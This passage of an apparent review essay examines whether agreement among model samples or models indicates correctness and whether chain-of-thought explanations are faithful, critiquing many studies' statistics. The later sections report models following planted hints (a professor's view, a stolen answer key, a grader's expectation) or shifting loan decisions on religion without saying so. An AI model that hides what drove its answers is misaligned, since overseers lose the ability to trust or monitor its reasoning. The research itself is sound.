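The correlation $r$ describes how much two samples tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. The program draws each sample separately, so one does not influence another. Samples have the same chance of being right on a given question because they come from the same model and prompt, but that chance varies from question to question. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of being right on every question, $r$ would be 0. If it were always right on 60 per cent of questions and always wrong on the rest, $r$ would be 1, and ten samples would give no more information about the truth than one. A model with a 95 per cent chance on half the questions and a 25 per cent chance on the other half has an $r$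 of about 0.5.

Ten samples are ten independent observations of what the model tends to answer. Like repeated readings from a faulty scale, they are much less useful for judging whether that answer is true. The formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide to the value of a vote.

### Asking other models

Asking different models, instead of sampling one model repeatedly, does not eliminate shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best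 single model 71.8 per cent. On a second set of sentences, the majority vote was right 77.7 per cent of the time, and the best single model 84.2 per cent.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Some of this gap may not reflect real mistakes, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagreed. On those pairs, a model can give a reasonable answer that most people rejected.

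Questions with firmer answers show a similar pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' published answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

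Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Ding used a stricter one that preserves how often each model picks each wrong letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer to 10 of the 15 GPQA questions they both missed, while the baseline predicted about 5. With Opus 4.7, 6 of 12 matched, which could plausibly be chance.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because they looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly, and required Llama to repeat the same mistake in every sample. A second model can therefore catch many of the first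 one's errors, while its agreement on the rest is still misleading. To detect self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activity of a second model as it read the first model's answer. Adding this to a similar classifier for the first model raised the AUROC on these errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

It may matter more how accurate the second model is than who made it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, this happens at a rate of

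$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both models accept the same 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Lowering both models' error rates to 15 per cent while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 open models, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without an answer key. The claims "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" can't both be true, so two models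 that accept both must share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, this check can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one.

Correlations between pairs of models can also make a large group look more reliable than it is. Voting can't find the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 models and finds that estimates from pairwise correlations put the share of such questions 2.5 to 8.3 times too low. These questions occurred when the models had to write out their answers to GPQA, but almost disappeared when the same material was multiple choice, probably because at least one of so many models will usually pick the right letter.

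Models become even less independent if they read one another's reasoning. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, replaced a model's own chain of thought with one from another model, or with one that several models had written together. They tested five open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 medical calculations. Another model first deleted any stated answer from the chain. Agreement between the models rose from 25 per cent to as much as 66 per cent, and some of the increase came from shared wrong answers. Average accuracy was 32 per cent when the models used their own chains and between 23 and 39 per cent when they all used a chain from one model. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b fell from 43 per cent with its own reasoning to 26 per cent with OpenThinker-7B's.

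Pal and colleagues also trained a small DeepSeek model to do better at these calculations. Afterwards, its chains led other models to agree 39 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent, but those models were no more accurate than before. An explanation can therefore make several models agree without making them right. (Deleting the stated answer may not have removed much, since a chain of thought for a calculation can contain every step but the last.)

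### Where agreement is still useful

Agreement is much more useful for choosing which answers to check first than for confirming that an answer is right. In Zhang and colleagues' data, answers with low consistency made up 10 per cent of the total but contained 40 per cent of the errors. A reviewer with time to check a tenth of the answers would find four times as many errors by checking those as by choosing at random, but would still miss the other 60 per cent. It therefore makes sense to check a random sample of the high-agreement answers as well. That sample would also give an estimate of how often they are wrong, which can't be worked out from agreement alone.

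Other scores that take little compute are not clearly better than self-consistency. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for the confidence the model stated in words, and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Agreement can also save computation. Ding simulated a program that stops sampling once a clear consensus appears. It needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50 and made no more errors. Bahuguna's version took eight samples and went on to a full vote of 64 only if fewer than three quarters of them agreed. Its accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote's, using 63 to 71 per cent of the samples. These savings are safe even if agreement is a poor guide to the truth, because the program only has to predict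 the result of the full vote.

Using agreement to decide when to call a larger model worked less well. In Ding's simulation on GPQA, a system that passed low-agreement questions from nano to mini and then to GPT-4.1 was right at most 36 per cent of the time. It did worse than mini alone, which was right 40 per cent of the time, because GPT-4.1 was no better than mini at the questions it received.

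## When explanations agree, are they faithful?

Researchers have no ground truth for faithfulness, so they have to compare agreement with a substitute measure. Two studies, from 2023 and 2025, reported that explanations that agree more are also more faithful. Both measured faithfulness with *early answering*, a test that cuts a chain of thought short and checks whether the answer changes. The evidence in both is weak, and later work has cast doubt on the test itself.

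### Asking the model how sure it is

In the earlier study, Tanneru and colleagues tested InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three OpenAI models that have long been superseded. They drew 100 questions from each of five datasets. GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv contain school mathematics problems, StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and the questions in Sports Understanding are about whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each question they used their ten paraphrases and five repeated samples. The results on faithfulness come from InstructGPT alone, and GPT-4 appears by name only in comparisons on GSM8K.

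The models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94.46 per cent across both kinds of explanation and all five datasets, even though the prompt gave 80 per cent as its example. It was slightly lower on the two common-sense datasets, but still close to 100 per cent, and it varied little.

Tanneru and colleagues call this overconfidence. The average alone doesn't prove overconfidence, since most explanations of easy sums may deserve a high score. The real problem is the lack of spread, because no threshold can separate good explanations from bad ones if nearly all get the same score.

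Models also tend to sound more certain than they should. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that, without special instructions, models wrote highly decisive answers even when they were very uncertain. Instructions to express uncertainty improved the match between wording and confidence by up to 0.2, on a scale where random wording would score about 0.5. No single prompt worked best for every model.

### Do right answers have steadier explanations?

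Tanneru and colleagues conclude that explanations agree more when the answer is right. They illustrate this with GPT-3.5, but a table in their appendix gives little support for that choice. It compares agreement for right and wrong answers using t-tests, which estimate how easily chance could produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. These are the p-values, with a minus sign where agreement was lower for right answers (assuming that a positive t-statistic means the reverse, as the paper's conclusion implies):

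| Dataset | GPT-3.5, paraphrases | GPT-3.5, samples | InstructGPT, paraphrases | InstructGPT, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.92 (−) | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| SVAMP | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.010 | 0.45 |
| ASDiv | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 |
| StrategyQA | 0.78 (−) | 0.33 (−) | 0.87 (−) | 0.92 (−) |
| Sports Understanding | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 (−) | 0.49 |

None of the ten differences for GPT-3.5 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Four of the ten for InstructGPT are significant, all on mathematics. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty tests. Three of the four remain significant at 0.25 per cent, a stricter level that allows for the number of tests. So InstructGPT's explanations probably did agree more when its answers to mathematics problems were right. The table shows no such pattern for the common-sense questions.

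Differences that the tests did not detect may still exist. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a t-test comparing its right and wrong answers has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation. Smaller differences are more likely to be missed.

Even the clear results for mathematics may be weak evidence about reasoning. A chain of thought for a sum normally ends with the answer, so samples with different answers also differ in their last step. Since wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones, their explanations would agree less even if the rest of the reasoning were equally consistent. Comparing only explanations that reach the same answer would remove this effect.

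### How early answering works

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced early answering to detect *post-hoc* reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled. In one of their questions, the model must work out what percentage of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own at least four televisions, given that 30 per cent own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model's chain of thought restates the two facts, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2 per cent, and picks option D.

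A researcher deletes the chain and asks the model for its most likely answer, then restores the chain one sentence at a time, asking again after each. If the model picks B, 24 per cent, until it sees the multiplication, and D from then on, its answer depends on the chain. If it picks D before seeing any of the chain, the steps made no difference to the answer.

Lanham and colleagues ran this test on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains for each question. They varied how much of the chain the model had seen, plotted how often its early answer matched its final one, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means cutting the chain short never changes the answer.

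The scores ranged from 0.44 for algebra problems to 0.02 for easy school science. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems, and less than 10 per cent of the time on the three lowest-scoring sets. Without a chain of thought, the model got 28 per cent of the algebra problems and 96 per cent of the easy science questions right. Across the eight sets, the score fell almost steadily as accuracy without a chain of thought rose.

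The test measures whether the answer depends on the written steps. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that this can understate or overstate faithfulness. The model that has memorized 28 as the answer to the peaches question gives it without any steps and scores 0, which seems right. But a model that can add 11 to 17 without writing anything down also scores 0, even if its chain describes exactly the addition it performed. A high score can also mislead, because the steps may change the answer but omit something else that influenced it, such as a hint in the prompt.

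Difficulty alone could therefore make agreement and early-answering scores move in opposite directions. On an easy question, a model tends to repeat the same explanation and can answer without it, so agreement is high and the score is low. On a hard question, the model needs the steps and its explanations vary more, so agreement is lower and the score is higher. If agreement and the score rise together in a study, the result is interesting because difficulty would produce the opposite, but how it arose needs careful checking.

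### Five datasets, five points

Following Lanham and colleagues, Tanneru and colleagues use early answering to measure the faithfulness of chains of thought across whole datasets. According to the captions, the figures that relate agreement to faithfulness plot InstructGPT's averages on the five datasets. The evidence for a correlation is therefore only five points, computed from 500 questions.

With chains of thought, the paper reports a positive correlation "for four datasets". If each dataset supplies only one point, it cannot have a correlation of its own, so the phrase presumably means that four of the five points rise together and the fifth does not fit. If agreement and faithfulness were unrelated, at least four of the five points would still rise together 14 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

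The datasets also differ in their number of possible answers. StrategyQA and Sports Understanding questions have two, while a mathematics problem has countless. A model that guesses after seeing half a chain will match its final answer about half the time on a two-way question and almost never on a mathematics problem, so early answering will tend to give mathematics a higher faithfulness score. If explanations of mathematics problems also agree more, for instance because there are fewer ways to write them, the average agreement and faithfulness scores will rise together across datasets even if agreement doesn't predict faithfulness within either kind of question.

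For ranked lists of words, Tanneru and colleagues use a different test. They replace the words that the model listed as important with synonyms, ask again, and check whether the new list has the replacements in the expected positions. They score the match with rank agreement, the same measure they use for agreement among repeated lists. A model can score well on both by producing the same list again, so some positive correlation between the two scores is built in. For example, a model that always listed the nouns of a question in order would get perfect scores on both, regardless of what it used to find the answer. (In the peaches example, the model's list consists of exactly the three nouns in the question.)

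### A larger test with graphs

Da and colleagues tested more models and compared their graph-based score with four others. For each question, they collected ten explanations, computed an uncertainty score from the differences among them, and correlated that score with faithfulness, as measured by early answering. A good uncertainty score should fall as faithfulness rises, so they look for negative correlations. Their main table covers GSM8K and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The DeepSeek-R1 model in the table is a version distilled into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The last three columns are baselines that use embeddings or an entailment model to measure how much the distances between explanations vary.

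| Questions and model | Graph | CoTA | Embedding | Entailment | Entailment logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| BoolQ, DeepSeek-R1 | −0.29 | −0.22 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| BoolQ, Llama 3.3 70B | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| BoolQ, Llama 3 8B | −0.24 | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| BoolQ, Phi-4 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
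| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | −0.35 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 | −0.22 | −0.40 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B | −0.43 | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 0.12 | −0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The graph score has the most negative correlation in six of the ten rows, although the caption says it "consistently" outperforms the others. On GSM8K with DeepSeek-R1, CoTA's correlation is −0.40 and the graph score's is −0.22. With Phi-4, the graph score's correlation is positive on both datasets, and at least one baseline does better on each. With GPT-4o-mini on BoolQ, the graph score's correlation is close to zero.

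The graph score correlates only modestly with faithfulness, even where it does best. Its strongest correlation, −0.43, corresponds to about 18 per cent of the variation in faithfulness, and the average correlation over the ten rows is −0.17. Da and colleagues report no margins of error, so the small values may not differ from zero.

The three baselines on the right mostly show the opposite pattern. Of their 30 correlations, 22 are positive, meaning the uncertainty score tended to be higher when early answering rated the explanations more faithful. If these baselines measure disagreement properly, explanations that disagreed more were rated more faithful. But all three, like the graph score, use the variance of distances, which can be low even when every explanation differs from every other. A correlation with any of these scores therefore doesn't directly show whether explanations that agree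 are more or less faithful.

### What counts as faithful, and was CoTA reversed?

An appendix to the paper defines the faithfulness score. If a chain has $n$ steps, $a$ is the final answer and $a_k$ is the answer that the model gives after seeing the first $k$ steps, the score is

$$V = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a]$$

where the symbol after the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Changed answers therefore count as faithful. If the model answers B, B, D and D as the four sentences about the Huhulians appear, and D is its final answer, the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

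The sum includes the complete chain, which should always match, so the highest possible score is 1 − 1/n, or 0.5 for a chain of two steps and 0.9 for a chain of ten. The sum omits the answer given without any chain, which Lanham and colleagues included. If the first step alone determines the answer, the model gives the same answer from $k=1$ onwards and the score is 0, the same as if no step mattered.

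These details favour long chains, and so do the false matches in CoTA. Length alone could therefore make CoTA and faithfulness rise together.

The direction of the CoTA column is unclear because Da and colleagues don't mention subtracting CoTA from 1 to turn agreement into uncertainty, yet they interpret its correlations like those of the other scores. If they did subtract it, the correlation of −0.40 means that explanations that agreed more were more faithful; otherwise, it means they were less faithful.

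Their table gives some evidence that CoTA was entered as plain agreement, without a subtraction. The entailment baseline also uses an entailment model to compare explanations, but it is meant to measure disagreement. Across the ten rows, its values rise as those of CoTA fall, with a correlation of −0.94, as one would expect if CoTA measured agreement. This isn't proof, since the entailment baseline takes a variance and CoTA doesn't. But if CoTA was entered as plain agreement, most of the CoTA results contradict the conclusion that Tanneru and colleagues drew with the same measure.

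### Scores for questions, not for explanations

Da and colleagues compute their correlations separately for each of 1,000 randomly chosen groups of 20 questions, with ten explanations per question. The uncertainty score comes from all ten explanations together, so it is the same for each of them and cannot show which ones to believe. At best, the correlations show that questions with more consistent explanations tend to have explanations that are more faithful on average.

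Suppose a model has memorized the answer to a problem. In eight of ten samples, it recalls the answer and writes the standard derivation. In the other two, it takes an unusual approach and gets its answer by working through the steps. Only the two unusual explanations are faithful, so a user who discarded the outliers would keep the eight unfaithful ones. This can happen even if agreement and faithfulness rise together across many questions.

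The data for a better test already exist. The formula for $V$ gives each explanation its own faithfulness score, and the table of distances shows how far each explanation is from the other nine. One could correlate faithfulness with distance within each question, which would also control for differences in difficulty between questions. Da and colleagues do not report this correlation. Tanneru and colleagues have an agreement score for each explanation, but they averaged it over whole datasets before comparing it with faithfulness.

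### Does early answering measure faithfulness?

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) adjusted Lanham and colleagues' measure of faithfulness to account for some models' preference for certain answer letters. The adjusted score correlated strongly with accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.74), so differences between models on this measure may mostly reflect how well they can do the task.

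Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared similar measures with human judgements, using chains of thought from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) that two experts had each labelled as faithful or unfaithful. One measure is how far the probability of the final answer moves when each step is removed in turn. If this measure worked, faithful chains would usually score higher than unfaithful ones. On 633 chains from two small open models, a randomly chosen faithful chain scored higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one only 34.9 per cent of the time, worse than guessing.

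A second measure, closer to early answering, records how much the model's answer probabilities change with each added step of the chain. It did little better, at 37.4 per cent.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can reconstruct a missing step, whereas a rationalization may make sense only as written. Consistent with this, the step-removal score for chains with correct answers averaged 0.230 when the experts considered the chain faithful and 0.405 when they considered it a rationalization.

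Human labels are not a perfect standard either. The experts could read the chains but not the model's internal processes, and 69 per cent of the chains they labelled unfaithful had wrong answers, so they may sometimes have mistaken bad reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. But that can't explain the whole result, because step removal did even worse (33.3 per cent) when Angdembay and colleagues looked only at chains with right answers. It also failed in the same direction on chains labelled by an experiment, in which the model changed its answer after receiving a hint but never mentioned the hint.

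If early answering has the same fault on the questions that Da and colleagues used, a positive link between agreement and their faithfulness score would be evidence that explanations that agree are less faithful. Nobody has shown that it does, and the fault was found with different models and questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem, with conclusions that can change between tasks or models. All tests of this kind also observe only a model's behavior. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) points out that a model can behave as its explanation predicts and still reach the answer by a different internal process.

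### Evidence from 2026

No replication of either experiment appears to have been published. Da and colleagues' CoTA column comes closest to repeating the work by Tanneru and colleagues, but its direction is uncertain. Three studies from 2026 address related questions with newer models.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* comes nearest to answering this question. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, and cited clinical concepts as reasons for their answers. To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed each cited concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3 per cent of the removals changed the answer. Removals changed the answer less often on questions where a model's answers agreed more, with a rank correlation of −0.466, and the correlation was negative for all six models. They also changed right answers less often (21.2 per cent) than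 wrong ones (39.8 per cent).

Part of this negative link may come from the method. If a model gives one answer 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time, two samples for the same question will differ 42 per cent of the time. If the researchers sampled the repeat answers at the same temperature, removing an irrelevant word would often seem to have changed the answer, which would never happen with a model that always gives the same answer. Even at temperature 0, a model that is nearly undecided may switch after any edit. Removing concepts that the model had not cited, as a control, would show how many changes occur anyway.

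The correlation of −0.466 also concerns agreement among answers, not explanations. The paper gives two measures of how much a model's explanations agree, but doesn't correlate either with faithfulness. A rough calculation from the averages for the six models gives correlations with the faithfulness score of −0.74 for the similarity of the explanations' embeddings and 0.14 for the overlap between the concepts cited in different runs. Six points are weak evidence, like the five from Tanneru and colleagues, but they don't support a positive link.

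By the same averages, a user could call one set of explanations stable or unstable, depending on the measure. Embedding similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.89, which looks like substantial agreement, but the overlap between cited concepts ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. GLM-4.7's explanations, for example, had a similarity of 0.83 and an overlap of 0.03.

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 problems from GSM8K. Mehta counted a sampled reasoning chain as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave when told not to explain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average score was 0.270 with one sample per problem, 0.891 with five and 0.661 with twenty.

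The jump from 0.270 to 0.891 suggests a fault in the experiment, though Mehta attributes it to "overthinking". The score is an average over separately drawn samples, so its expected value should not depend on the number of samples. The program had to extract a number from each reply, and a misread number would usually produce a mismatch, which counted as faithful. The study also doesn't test whether chains that agree are more faithful, so it is poor evidence either way.

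The best support for a link between uncertainty and unfaithfulness comes from Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They used a language model to identify which earlier steps logically support each later step in a chain of reasoning. They then compared the tested model's predictions for a step when it saw all the earlier text with its predictions when it saw only the supporting steps. The difference shows how much the model relied on text other than the supporting steps. They define a step's unfaithfulness as this reliance divided by the step's total dependence on earlier steps.

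To check the measure, they gave a model its own original answer, told it that an expert considered the answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose on all three datasets, including from 3.1 to 5.0 per cent on one set of mathematics problems. This is some evidence that the measure responds to hidden influences.

Liu and colleagues found that in five open models, less faithful answers tended to be less certain, with rank correlations between 0.330 and 0.796. They measured uncertainty within a single response, by how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible tokens in the answer. They did not compare repeated explanations, though a model with widely spread probabilities will usually give more varied samples.

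The link held only for the final answer. For the chain as a whole, unfaithfulness had no clear relation to uncertainty about the answer, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.15 for the largest model. Some of the link may also result from how reliance is calculated. If a model is almost certain of its answer with or without the extra text, the two sets of predictions can hardly differ, so the measured reliance on that text will be small. The memorized answer to the peaches question would pass this test too, because the model would predict 28 with near certainty from the supporting steps alone, and its measured reliance on anything else would be close to zero.

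## Do explanations hold up when the input is changed?

An explanation implies predictions about other cases. If a problem says that Jake has 17 peaches and Steven has 11 more, a model might explain that Steven has 28 because 17 plus 11 is 28. The model should then answer 30 when Jake has 19 peaches, and still answer 28 when Jake's name is changed to Maria. *Explanation-behaviour consistency* is how well the model's answers match these predictions. Unlike early answering, which edits the chain of thought, a test that edits the question works for any kind of explanation, including one written after the answer.

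Changing the input is a harder test than repeating the question, because asking a model the same question twenty times never produces a case that could show its explanation is wrong.

### Planted hints

Some predictions come from what an explanation leaves out. If a prompt contains a professor's opinion and the model's reasons don't mention it, a reader will assume the model would have given the same answer without it. Turpin and colleagues tested this assumption in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by planting hints in prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) gives a simplified example in which the model must decide whether 3! equals 3 or 6. Without a hint, it multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 and picks 6. When the user suggests 3, it writes that 3! = 3, picks that option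 and never mentions the suggestion.

Two years later, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint in more explicit wording. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. The five kinds that were sentences or tags in the prompt moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 of 29,880 runs.

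Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought openly depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed the unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Answers changed, out of 5,976 | Acknowledged, % (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged, % (phrase search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
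| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A metadata tag gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The professor hint shows how much the acknowledgement rate depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. A model may write that the professor believes B, say it will check for itself, and then argue for B on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. With Sonnet as the judge, acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

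Some explanations may not mention the hint because it did not influence the answer. The sixth hint only moved the target option to first place, and the answer switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs. If models switch by accident about that often, accidents make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases for the earlier-conversation hint. Excluding those accidental switches would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5 to about 50 per cent.

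Users often see only the final reply, which omits the hint much more often than the hidden thinking does. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the hidden thinking but only 28.6 per cent of the replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint but suppress it in the reply. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a reply that gives little more than a letter leaves out all reasons, including the hint.

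### Factors that nobody planted

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for omissions in models' explanations of more realistic decisions. Their program has a language model read a few inputs, such as loan applications, and suggest factors that might affect the outcome. It then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasizes a factor and one that removes it, and compares the tested model's decisions. The program reports an *unverbalized bias* if the decisions shift in one direction by more than chance would explain and the tested model cites the factor as a reason no more than 30 per cent of the time when the two decisions differ.

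In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income. It approved the other, which had the same ratio, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

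Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. To check the program, they instructed a Gemma model to favour certain factors. The program found 85 per cent of the biases the model was told to hide, and correctly flagged none of those the model stated openly.

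The average effect of religion is more certain than its effect in any single pair. The reported effect and p-value imply that the decisions differed in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs, about 220 times in favour of the minority applicant and 130 times the other way. Many of these differences were probably unrelated to religion, since almost any edit changes some close decisions. With only one response per version, it is impossible to tell which of the 220 differences religion caused. In some of them, the debt ratio may have been the real reason.

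### Why more samples may not reveal the omission

Suppose a bank tests the loan model by resampling instead. It submits the same application, including the sentence about religion, twenty times. If the model never cites religion, all twenty explanations discuss the debt ratio. Comparing the explanations can't reveal an omission they all share, even though their agreement looks reassuring.

Resampling can help if a model mentions the influence occasionally. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much. They drew 128 samples for each question with a planted hint. If $n$ samples follow the hint and $c$ of these mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ such samples mentions it is

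$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 5 of 100 samples mention the hint, a random draw of 16 from those 100 has a 59 per cent chance of including at least one of the 5. If none of the 100 mentions it, the chance is zero however many are drawn.

The results depended on the model and the kind of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a small Gemma model's score reached nearly 0.9 with sixteen samples, while the scores of two small Llama models rose but stayed below 0.5. When the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares beside the right options, the scores of all three models hardly rose. The score of Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, rose with every kind of hint, but most with the professor's opinion. These figures are rough because the model used to detect mentions of the hint in the reasoning chains was often wrong. Only 36 per cent of the mentions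 it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many explanations that omit a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They argue that the hint shapes the reasoning every time, but a short text has room for only some of the reasons. The rise in scores as more samples are drawn doesn't establish this. If a model mentions the hint at random in 13 per cent of samples, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen samples is 0.89. If it mentions the hint in 0.5 per cent, the chance is only 0.08. Different rates of mention are therefore enough to produce both the steep curves and the flat ones.

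Even where extra samples reveal the hint's influence, a score based on agreement would favor the explanations that omit it. If one explanation in twenty includes the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, a user who kept the typical explanations would discard that one.

### Would changing the stated factors change the answer?

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tests everything that a model claims, whereas a hint tests only for one omission that the experimenter already has in mind. The study was done at BNY, a bank, and uses two tasks with 100 invented inputs each. In the first, a model reads a client profile with 18 fields, such as age and financial goals, and recommends one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it reads a prompt that contains three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice, and rates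 the risk from 1 to 5. In both tasks, it also names, in order, the three factors that most influenced its decision.

"Most influenced" can mean two things. A factor is *necessary* if changing it would change the decision, and *sufficient* if it would preserve the decision when the other information is gone. For a model $M$ that originally decided $y$, the scores for factor $f$ are

$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \neq y\right] \qquad PS(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[M(x_{+f}^{(t)}) = y\right]$$

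Here $x_{-f}$ is the input with only $f$ changed, $x_{+f}$ is the input with $f$ kept and the other changeable information removed, and $n$ is the number of valid trials, at most three. If changing a client's age makes the model pick a different advisor in two trials out of three, age has a necessity score of 0.67. If the model picks the original advisor in one trial out of three when age is the only information it gets about the client, the sufficiency score is 0.33.

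The two scores can disagree for good reasons. For example, when a client's age and retirement goals both point to the same advisor, either may be sufficient and neither necessary. The prompt asked the models to consider both sufficiency and necessity before ranking the factors, so the test checks what they were told to report.

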